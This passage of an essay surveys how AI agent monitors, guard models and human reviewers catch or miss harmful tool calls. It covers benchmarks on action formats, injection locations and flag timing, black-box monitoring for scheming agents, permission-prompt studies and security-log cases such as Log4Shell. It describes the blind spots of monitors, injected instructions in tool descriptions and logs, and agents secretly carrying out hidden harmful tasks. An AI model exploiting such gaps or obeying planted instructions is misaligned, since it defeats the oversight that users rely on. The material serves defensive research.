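A monitor can judge whether a stranger's address belongs in `bcc` only if it gives that field some weight. A researcher could measure that weight directly by having Maria's agent leak the same sales figure in the body of an email, in a web address passed as an argument, in a request header and in an attachment's filename. Her request, the earlier messages and the monitor would stay the same, and the monitor would get the complete record each time. If it missed 5% of the leaks in the body and 30% of those in filenames, at the same false-positive rate, the 25-point difference would measure its blind spot for filenames.

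Each version would also need a counterpart with a harmless value in the same place. Otherwise, a monitor that flagged every long filename would appear to be good at finding secrets in filenames.

A direct test would move the same harmful value between a body, an argument, a header and a filename while keeping everything else fixed. Three benchmarks from 2026 each come close to part of this test, but they instead vary the form of the action, the location of a malicious instruction, or the question the monitor has to answer, so their evidence about fields is indirect.

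### The same action as a call, a command or a sentence

Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept an action's effect the same and changed only how the agent wrote it. They started from TS-Bench, a collection of single agent steps from *ToolSafe* (2026). Each step has a label (safe or unsafe), the user's request, the history so far and the agent's next action. The action consists of a short rationale, a tool name and arguments in JSON, a common format for structured data. Here is how Maria's email might look in each form:

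| Form | The action |
|---|---|
| JSON call | `send_email` with `{"to": "tom@orchard.example", "subject": "September sales"}` |
| Python | `execute_python` with `send_email(to='tom@orchard.example', subject='September sales')` |
| Shell command | `execute_bash` with `send_email --to tom@orchard.example --subject 'September sales'` |
| Prose | I will now email tom@orchard.example with the subject September sales. |

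The Python and shell forms matter because coding agents do much of their work through general tools that run code or commands. In these forms, the recipient is a few characters inside a longer string rather than a separate argument.

A program wrote the Python and shell versions, converted each one back, and kept it only if the tool and arguments matched the original exactly. A model wrote the prose versions, which had to contain every argument's value word for word. The main tests used 1,938 steps, 864 of them unsafe.

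Some guards don't always give the same answer to the same input, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger also made two placebo edits. One added a space after the action, and the other added the definition of a code tool that the action didn't use. For each form, they counted only the verdict changes beyond the number that the matching placebo produced.

The results cover eleven guards: five specialised ones, five general-purpose models, and one of those models tested a second time without the user's request. The table shows the results for the shell form on steps from AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests.

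| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in JSON form | Change in shell form, in points | Harmless actions newly blocked, of 868 | Harmful actions newly missed, of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | 411 | 3 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 259 | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | 268 | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | 196 | 3 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | 30 | 1 |
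| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When actions were in shell form, four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless ones but missed almost no additional harm. Safiron caught about 66% of harmful actions, up from 31%, but only by blocking about 63% of the harmless ones. The unfamiliar form made these guards block more readily, which is a different fault from overlooking a field. Overblocking could still lead to missed harm if a company whose guard stops three in ten harmless commands raises the threshold or turns the guard off.

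The result also shows that a good benchmark score can reveal little about how a guard behaves in a real product. *ToolSafe* introduced TS-Guard and ranked it best overall when guards had to give three-level safety ratings. On the 4,826 steps from what Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark, the shell form raised its false-positive rate by 37.8 points. Training on JSON can't fully explain this, because StepGuard was also trained on JSON and hardly changed. StepGuard's training data contrasted different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to attend to what an action does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested only five specialised guards, so they can't say which property made the difference. Three of the five, Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, are also weaker evidence because they were built to judge whole runs or plans rather than single steps.

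The prose form is more relevant to peripheral fields because it moves the values out of the arguments and into a sentence. A guard that gives more weight to prose than to arguments should catch more harm in this form. Two guards did so on AgentDojo, Llama 4 Maverick by 6.9 points and TS-Guard by 4.3. Part of Llama's gain may be noise, since adding an unused tool definition raised its detection rate by 3.7 points. The detection rates of the other general-purpose models changed by less than one point.

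In AgentDojo, however, the main sign of harm is the planted instruction in the history. The AgentHarm steps are more informative here because the harm is in the call itself. On those steps, no guard caught more harm when the argument values were in prose. This is fair evidence against a large blind spot for arguments, at least in the models tested. Four of the specialised guards could not be tested because they accept only a structured record. The test also changed all the arguments of an action at once, so it doesn't show how a guard would treat one odd address among dozens of ordinary values.

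### A parser in front of the guard

For the four unstable guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger propose a parser of about forty lines that processes the action first:

1. It recognises that the agent is calling the Python or shell tool, and takes out the string of code.
2. It splits the string according to the rules of that language, which gives the name of the underlying tool and each of its arguments.
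3. It writes these in the original JSON layout and passes them to the guard.

The guard then receives the same input as if the agent had made an ordinary call, so it gives its original verdict again. This needs no experiment to establish, because the parser reverses the program that rewrote the actions. The parser also works only on code of that kind, where each command is equivalent to a single tool call in a known style.

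The code that agents write is much less orderly. A command may contain loops and variables, or it may depend on instructions in another file, as `make clean` does. But for a simple command that sends an email, a parser could extract `bcc` as a separate field. Maria's company could then check the address against an allow-list and also pass it to a guard.

### Instructions and secrets in different places

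*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied where the problem appeared in a record. The researchers collected runs in which agents had successfully completed ordinary multi-step tasks. A program edited each run to introduce one of 12 problems and cut off the record at that point. The benchmark has about 90 records for each problem. The researchers tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards, though not every guard could do every version of the task.

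The table shows the share of records that each of five guards flagged when given definitions of the risks. The last two guards are specialised. An "invented value" is one the agent made up because the tool required it and the user had not supplied it.

| Guard | Instruction in a tool description | Instruction in a tool's output | Access key in an argument | Invented value in an argument | Harmless records |
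|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 93% | 100% | 18% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 33% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 20% | 85% | 37% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B guard | 4% | 4% | 82% | 0% | 4% |

The first two columns appear to show a blind spot. Four of these guards flagged malicious instructions much less often in a tool's description, which is a peripheral field, than in a tool's output, such as the text of a web page. With about 90 records in each group, gaps of 32 points or more are too large to be chance. In this version of the task, 16 of the 17 results that Chen and colleagues report go in the same direction. Many of the differences are small, though, because most of the remaining guards also flagged at least 79% of the harmless records, which left them little room to do better on one field than another.

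The gap has other possible causes besides the field. Tool descriptions come at the start of a record, while a malicious output comes at the end, where Chen and colleagues cut the record off. They suspect that models give more weight to recent material. The instructions in their examples also differed in wording. The one in the output openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, which is a familiar warning sign, while the one in the description read like an extra duty of the tool. They also counted any call to a tool with a poisoned description as a violation, even if the call itself was ordinary, so a guard that focused on the agent's action could reasonably find nothing wrong.

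The two columns on arguments are evidence against a simple rule that monitors neglect peripheral fields. All three general-purpose models in the table flagged every record in which the agent passed an access key to a tool that had no use for one. An access key is conspicuous anywhere, and here it was also in a parameter the tool didn't need. But the same models flagged invented values less often than harmless records, although the harmless records were complete runs, which may have given the models more to flag. An invented value looks normal until the model compares it with the user's request.

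A stranger's address in `bcc` is more like the invented value than the access key, because it has the same form as Tom's address and only Maria's request shows that it doesn't belong. A monitor may therefore read the field and still miss the problem because it doesn't compare the address with her request.

Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that guards are limited mainly by how well they read structured data. Across models, scores on their benchmark correlated at about 0.8 with scores on a test of spotting false statements in text generated from structured data. The correlation was 0.63 with coding ability and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. But these correlations come from few models, and a model that reads structured data better may also be better in other ways that matter more.

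Pramod and colleagues dispute the conclusion. In their tests, two families of guard models did poorly on prompt injection, so they tried presenting messages separately rather than joined. This changed the AUC by no more than 0.019, and they concluded that the guards did poorly because of what they were looking for. However, this test regrouped the messages without changing the structured data inside them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed the structure itself, and their results support Chen and colleagues for most specialised guards but not for the strongest general-purpose models.

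### The same conversation with a different question

Pramod and colleagues show that the question a monitor must answer can matter as much as what it can read. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 traces covering prompt injection and the decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into smaller requests that each look innocent.

Two of the monitors received the whole conversation up to the current message and ran on the same model, Gemma 4 26B. The first rated how malicious the tasks were when taken together. Its AUC was 0.96 on decomposition attacks but 0.52 on injection, hardly better than guessing. The second rated only the agent's current action, with the rest of the conversation as context. Its AUC was 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection.

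The first monitor failed on injection because every injection trace contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces the highest possible score. It clearly detected the instruction in the tool's output, but weighted it so heavily that the score barely depended on whether the agent obeyed.

Whether these flags were mistakes depends on the monitor's job. A company might want to know about a planted instruction even if its agent ignored it, and Anthropic's input probe exists to find such text. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because they want to know whether the agent did anything harmful.

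The pattern doesn't depend on using Gemma as the monitor, which also wrote most of the text in the traces. On injection, AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across ten models when the monitor judged the action, and from 0.50 to 0.71 across nine when it judged the whole conversation. The lowest score for judging the action came from the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 0.98, so asking about the action helps most when the model is capable enough to judge it.

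The specialised guards were in between. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 on decomposition to 0.80 on injection, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. According to Pramod and colleagues, these guards sort text into categories of harmful content, and no category covers an agent that acts on an instruction its user never gave. For example, Maria's agent could copy in a stranger without any offensive text appearing in the record.

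### When a flag counts

Pramod and colleagues calculated AUC from the highest score a monitor gave anywhere in a trace, so the AUC can hide bad timing. A monitor that flagged the user's first message, or the agent's closing note after it had sent the email, would get the same credit as one that flagged the call in time to stop it.

They therefore defined a harm window:

W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. O_exec is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one trace of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out stolen data at message 68. The window runs from message 25 (E) to message 68 (O_exec), so a first flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. In Maria's four-message trace, the window would contain only the second message,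 the call that copies in the stranger.

The next table adds two monitors. One sees a single message at a time. In the other, a model first picks out suspicious quotations from the conversation and then scores them without seeing the rest. The window columns give the share of harmful traces in which the first flag fell inside the window, with false positives at most 10%.

| What the monitor gets and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: in window |
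|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole conversation; the tasks together | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| Whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Selected quotations; how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor with the highest AUC on decomposition had the worst timing. Even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window only half the time. These figures overstate the monitors' performance because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same harmless traces they used for testing. Setting the thresholds on separate traces lowered Gemma's results on decomposition by about 12 points on average.

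Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. With thresholds set on separate traces, each monitor's first flag was late in at most 3% of harmful decomposition traces. The monitor that judged the tasks together often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, the share of flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%.

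They also examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparatory steps that their definition of the window deliberately excludes, such as drafting a fraudulent message. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. Early flags therefore cause more interruptions without letting more attacks succeed.

Early flags make the decomposition results less useful for studying fields. A monitor that flags the user's request is credited with catching the trace before the agent has written a recipient, path or web address, so its AUC is little evidence of whether it would have noticed the decisive value. Injection is a stricter test because the window usually contains only two messages, one in which the agent says what it will do and one with the tool call.

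### Detection without the agent's prose

The agents in this benchmark usually announce an action before they take it, however, which makes it hard to tell whether monitors read tool-call arguments. For every harmful injection trace, Pramod and colleagues also checked that the agent's first harmful turn either named the target, such as the recipient or account, or said that it was following the planted instruction. A monitor could therefore have done well on injection by reading only the agent's prose. The same monitor might do worse if Maria's agent added an address to `bcc` without saying so.

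Pramod and colleagues ran one small test of this on the decomposition traces. They took 50 harmful traces and hid first the user's stated intent, then the agent's narration as well. The monitor that judged the tasks together caught 70% of the original traces, 72% with the intent hidden, and 84% with both hidden, so it evidently didn't need the prose. But the researchers kept the threshold they had set on ordinary harmless traces and didn't hide the same text in those. Gaps alone may make a trace look more suspicious, so the rise to 84% doesn't show that prose hinders a monitor.

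Control evaluations, which test safeguards on the assumption that an agent may be working against its users, provide evidence on a larger scale. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the monitor the user's messages, the tool calls and the tools' output, but not the agent's internal reasoning. They left the reasoning out because it may not reflect how the agent made its decision, training can make it unreadable, and future models may not write it down.

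Storf and colleagues chose their monitors' instructions using 2,000 synthetic runs, then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents worked with real software. In half of the test runs, the agent carried out a hidden harmful task. The monitors could distinguish these runs from the others to a meaningful degree, even though the test runs were more realistic than the synthetic ones. A simple search for good instructions worked as well as more intensive optimisation.

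A monitor can find evidence of harm in an agent's actions without reading the agent's reasoning. The test runs probably made detection easier, because the hidden tasks were clearly serious and Storf and colleagues kept only the runs in which the agent completed them, excluding about 49% of the runs with a hidden task. The monitor also received the calls and their output together, so its success can't be attributed to any one field.

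Prose can mislead a monitor as well as help it. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses to take the first harmful step. The monitor that judged the tasks together treated the refusal as strong evidence of harm, giving it an average score between 8 and 9.3 out of 10 on most models, apparently because the agent had named the danger it was refusing to cause. Asking about the current action solved only part of the problem. The monitor that did this scored the refusal close to 1 on nearly every model, but on most models it had already flagged between 28% and 48% of these traces at an earlier message.

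Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested how prose affects guards' judgments of single steps by removing the rationale that the agent writes before each call. On AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3.2 points fewer harmless actions and caught no less harm, because the rationale had been repeating the planted instruction. Three other guards blocked more harmless actions without the rationale, with increases of 3.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.0 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 11.9 for AgentDoG. The rationale had apparently led these guards to let more harmless actions through. Anthropic withholds such rationales from auto mode's classifier, but these results suggest that doing the same for another guard could make it somewhat less accurate on harmless actions.

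Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested where a guard gets its information about the agent's intent. Without the user's request, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 76% of harmful actions on AgentHarm. Removing the rationale as well lowered this by 4.4 points, but removing only the rationale caused no drop. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that a guard infers intent from the rationale, though the size of the 4.4-point drop suggests that the rationale plays a more modest role. With neither the request nor the rationale, Gemini still caught about 72% of harmful actions from the tool call and the earlier history.

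## What human reviewers and security log reviews catch and miss

The monitors in those tests were all language models. Many agents still rely on a person to read permission prompts and approve or reject actions one at a time. Anthropic measured how well people do this in a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

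| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. Human testers rejected only 6 of these 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Running a command only if both the classifier and the tester approved it would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

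People also rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester got only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may instead have been clicking faster from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the study itself. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and less sense of what was normal. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

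The study measures attention to whole commands, not to particular fields. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading misses both the prose and the arguments. The result suggests that Maria would probably overlook a stranger's address in `bcc` after a long day of prompts, but it doesn't show that she would overlook it more often than a threat in the body.

### Plans, prompts and sessions without either

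In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans are written in prose, while requests to act are often commands. The difference fits the idea that people engage with prose and skip structured fields.

Users may reject plans more often than single actions for reasons other than how each is written. They can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. Most single actions are probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To isolate the effect of form, a researcher would have to show the same action to some people as a sentence and to others as a command.

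Many users have also reduced the number of permission prompts they get. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In those sessions, no person reviews any of an action's fields before it runs.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

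In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Reviewers may pay more attention when prompts are rare, though even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands.

### Harm behind a familiar name

A browser game provides some evidence about which parts of a prompt people use. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analyses about 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 runs. Players missed about a third of the threats. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they knew to look for threats, and about 34% of the commands were harmful.

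Three of the game's 37 threats were requests to run a project script with a familiar name. The command looked routine, but the script contained the harmful part, and the game displayed the suspicious contents in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Players missed these threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of a similar kind.

The evidence was therefore on the screen but outside the command the player had to approve. scalex.dev suggests that players may not have read the history closely. Some may have read it and thought the script looked normal, since many legitimate scripts send data to outside services. The three threats also differed from the others in ways besides the location of the evidence, and their individual miss rates ranged from 44.9% to 64.7%.

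If players did skip the history, they concentrated on the command and neglected the agent's message and the code in it, which is the reverse of reading the prose and skipping the arguments. This suggests that reviewers may concentrate on whatever they are asked to approve, whether or not it's prose.

The game also shows how people respond to a command's arguments. Players blocked about 88% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a machine. They also blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build files, which a developer can easily recreate. Two deletion commands may differ only in the folder they name, so the gap suggests that many players took the target into account. The false alarms suggest that others reacted to the word for "delete".

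Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the harmless commands. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose near the end of a run, though the rise could be due to fatigue or time pressure. Because this was a timed game with volunteers, its results are better for comparing kinds of threat than for estimating how often people miss them at work.

### What a web-server log line contains

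Permission prompts catch actions beforehand. Afterwards, investigators often rely on ordinary security logs, which computer systems kept long before agents existed. Suppose Tom clicks the link in Maria's email. The web server will probably write one line about his visit in a standard layout called the combined log format:

| Part of the line | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Visitor's network address | `203.0.113.7` |
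| Username, if the server checked one | none |
| Date and time | 5 October 2026, 10:02:17 |
| Request line | `GET /view?doc=september&from=maria HTTP/1.1` |
| Status | `200`, which means success |
| Size of the reply's content | 5,120 bytes |
| Referrer, the page that Tom came from | none |
| User agent, the program that made the request | the name and version of Tom's browser |

The older common log format leaves out the last two rows. Neither format includes the body of the request or the reply, and both omit nearly all headers, including the one that carries an access token. Administrators can add headers to the log, but they must choose each one.

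This log records the web address, a peripheral field, but not the body of the request, which holds the main content. Sales figures in a web address would appear in the request line, but if Maria's agent posted the same figures in the body, the log would show only the address it posted to. It also wouldn't show how much the agent sent, because the size it records is that of the reply.

The company whose data leaks usually doesn't have the receiving server's log, and its own gateway may record only the site's name. The server's log wouldn't help with attacks that arrive through response headers either, because a log line of this kind wouldn't record the instructions that Andrews and Khodayari found there.

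### An application ID in the 2023 email theft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, reports that the hackers had obtained a key Microsoft created in 2016 to sign access tokens and used it to forge tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted as genuine.

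*Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes a theft of emails from a government agency. The evidence was in an audit log that records when a program opens items in a mailbox and identifies the program by an application ID. The government agency noticed IDs that didn't normally access its mail. The text of the emails held no evidence, because reading an email doesn't change it. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the theft.

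This peripheral field was the best evidence available, but it helped only because the State Department had done three things that most victims hadn't:

- It had bought a premium licence. Without one, Microsoft's customers couldn't get this log.
- It had listed the applications that used its mailboxes and written a rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something deviated from the usual pattern.
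- Its analysts investigated the alerts, although the activity could have been normal and the rule had given false alarms before.

Buying the licence wouldn't have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail because it was so large, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. Reviewers also need to know which application IDs are normal before they can spot a suspicious one. The State Department's rule supplied that baseline, just as Maria's request does for a reviewer checking a stranger's address.

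Most other victims could not reconstruct what had happened. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for them once it identified them, but it couldn't supply records of events it had never logged. Microsoft first dated the break-in at the Commerce Department to June 21, but logs it provided later showed access on June 6. British investigators couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the victims there lacked the same log.

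The signing key also helped Microsoft find those victims. By late June, Microsoft knew which key had signed the forged tokens, and its own systems no longer used that key, so every new token with that signature had to be a forgery. Microsoft could make this check without judging whether the behaviour looked normal. But it didn't have the records to establish how the hackers had obtained the key, and nine months later it was still investigating 46 hypotheses.

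CISA recreated part of the attack and concluded that the hackers couldn't have read the mail without creating entries in the audit log. The mail service wrote those entries, so the log didn't depend on what the intruder chose to report, unlike an agent's description of its own command, which the agent writes itself.

According to CISA, Microsoft has since opened the expanded logs to all federal agencies that used its audit product, whatever their licence, and doubled the default storage period to 180 days. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* lists access to mail items among the events in the standard version.

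The case shows that a field of this kind can be decisive, but not how often it is. It was discovered because one organisation was checking the right field. Thefts that leave evidence only in fields nobody checks are much less likely to end up in an official report.

### Log4Shell and the risk of recording a field

Logging a field can be dangerous if the logging software does more than store the text. Log4j is a free component that thousands of Java programs use to write their logs. In 2013 its developers accepted a feature that could look up information elsewhere while writing a log entry. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) explains that anyone who could get the right text into a log message could make the machine fetch and run code from a server they controlled. This flaw became known as Log4Shell.

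The user-agent header was an easy way to attack Log4j, since the visitor's software can put any text in it. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2022) uses the header as its example and explains that operators may log it to learn which browsers they should support. A warning from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, gives the same example (*Kritische Schwachstelle in log4j veröffentlicht (CVE-2021-44228)*, 2021).

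Attackers also tried many other fields. Japan's computer emergency response team (JPCERT/CC) monitored the attacks with a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and study attacks. *Observation of Attacks Targeting Apache Log4j2 RCE Vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228)* (JPCERT/CC, 2021) reproduces a request with a hostile string in its URL and in more than 60 headers. In the first ten days after the flaw became public, the honeypot recorded 592 visits and 6,695 such strings, about 11 per visit.

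The user-agent header in the request that JPCERT/CC reproduces named an ordinary browser, so a reviewer who checked only that header would have found nothing wrong. A line in the combined log format would have included the hostile string twice, in the request line and the referrer, and omitted the other headers. Hiesgen and colleagues also saw the same string arrive in many different requests, and think the senders were probably testing which data each program logged.

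A vulnerable program could run the attacker's code while it was still writing the log entry, so a better reviewer couldn't have prevented the initial damage. Filters that inspected incoming requests offered some protection, but JPCERT/CC warned that attackers were disguising the strings to get past them. It recommended updating Log4j or removing the component that performed the lookups. For systems that owners couldn't update immediately, BSI suggested overwriting unnecessary headers with fixed values before they reached the program.

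Log searches for the strings also returned many results that didn't indicate a break-in, because security researchers were scanning for vulnerable machines too. CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, a joint advisory with agencies from four other countries, told defenders to look for signs of successful attacks rather than scans. Andrews gives similar advice about headers aimed at AI agents.

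One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j vulnerability. The Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but noted that many organisations didn't collect data on it. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Log4Shell is a weak argument for logging less. Storing a hostile string as plain text does no harm, and the string may help an investigator work out how an attack began. The danger came from software that treated the string as an instruction, and the fix removed that behaviour without removing the field from the log.

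### Language models as log readers

Language models can help with logs too large for people to read by summarising them, grouping related alerts or investigating incidents. But logs contain text from strangers, including user agents, page titles and filenames, and a model could follow an instruction in that text, much as Log4j did.

Log4j responded only to expressions in a particular format, so developers could fix it by disabling the feature that processed them. A language model has no equivalent feature to disable, since an ordinary sentence can work as an instruction.

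Text that an attacker plants in a log could lead a model reading the log to treat a harmful entry as routine. It could also cause false alarms, as planted instructions did for one of Pramod and colleagues' monitors. If the model can close alerts, delete records or change settings, an instruction in the log could cause damage directly.

Giving a model more fields therefore gives it more evidence, but can also expose it to more hostile text, depending on the field. The server writes the time, status and size of a reply, and these values leave little room for an instruction. But a visitor can write almost anything in a user agent or a URL parameter. Auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier partly to keep hostile text from reaching it.

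An ordinary program can sometimes check a risky field and pass on only the result. The State Department's rule needed no language model because it compared application IDs with an established pattern. For Maria's email, a program could report to the model that `bcc` contains an address the farm has never used. The model wouldn't have to read the supplier's title, so the instruction in the title couldn't influence the verdict. But the model couldn't explain how the address got there, so someone would have to find the title in the original log.

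## Requirements for what a monitor must cover, and what they cost

A program that reports unfamiliar addresses in `bcc` protects Maria only if it checks every email her agent sends. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because permissions may have changed since. A user who tells a coding agent to "always allow" a command is also reusing an old decision.

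Three years earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, had described a mechanism to do this checking, called a reference monitor. It sits between programs and the files, devices and other programs they request, and compares each request with a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that no request bypass it, and that it be small enough to test completely. One operating system of the time failed to meet these requirements because it suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program was running, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test.

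A destination allow-list can meet all three conditions. A language model that judges tool calls can't meet the third, because nobody can test how it responds to every possible input. A company can still use such a model, but the company also needs a small, simple program to ensure that no call runs without the model's verdict.

Complete mediation has had less influence than some other principles in the 1975 paper. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, puts it among those that "have failed to thrive", whereas least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs, became a staple of security practice.

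### Every call and every field

Anderson illustrated permissions with a table that has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. The row for Maria's agent might have "send" under the email tool. A monitor that enforced this table would check every call, but it would approve the email that copies in a stranger, because it would check only whether the agent may send email, not who receives it.

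The farm could fix this by giving each recipient a column too. The monitor would then have to look up every address in `to` and `bcc` before it approved the call. Complete mediation doesn't specify which values in a call need their own permission, so someone has to decide. In 1975 the object was typically a file or a region of memory that the operating system already tracked, but in a tool call it may be an address in an argument, a URL parameter or an access token in a header.

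A monitor that checks every field of a call can still miss some of the call's effects. For example, a call that sends a stored draft by its ID doesn't contain the recipient. A more useful requirement would list the facts that determine what an action does, such as who receives the data, which account the service acts on and what the agent sends. The monitor would have to obtain those facts even if they are in an earlier call or on another machine.

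### What laws and standards name

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically log "events" that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. It specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks out faces in a crowd.

These rules don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I). An agent that emails a fruit farm's sales reports would probably fall into neither group.

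Two draft standards are meant to help companies comply. CEN, the European standards body, sent out its *AI trustworthiness framework* for comment in May 2026. The framework defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. The other draft is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard summarised in *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technical association VDE.

The US catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, is older than today's agents but more specific about what a log entry should contain.

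| Rule or draft | What it names | Arguments, destinations or tool descriptions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events; for remote biometric identification, the times of use, the database, the matching input and the people who verified the result | None |
| CEN draft | Changes in inputs, performance, security status and stored data | None among its general examples of events |
| ISO/IEC 24970 draft | Errors and how the system handled them, times, component identifiers and user IDs | None in VDE's summary |
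| NIST SP 800-53, on audit records | The type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and who or what was involved | Destination addresses and filenames, as examples |

Even the NIST wording may not help Maria. A destination address in a security log is often a network address, so an entry could contain the address of the farm's mail service and omit the stranger in `bcc`. A strict auditor might argue, however, that the stranger was "involved" and belongs in the record.

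The AI Act's wording is general because the same article covers systems that have little in common, many of which make no tool calls. The CEN draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. This definition could be read as covering tool-call arguments, since nobody could verify that an email agent stayed within its purpose without knowing whom it wrote to. But a company could also log only the time and the name `send_email`, call that an event, and believe it had complied.

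*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough where people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated a task or who was supposed to check it, which a list of tool calls doesn't record.

### Checking arguments before a call runs

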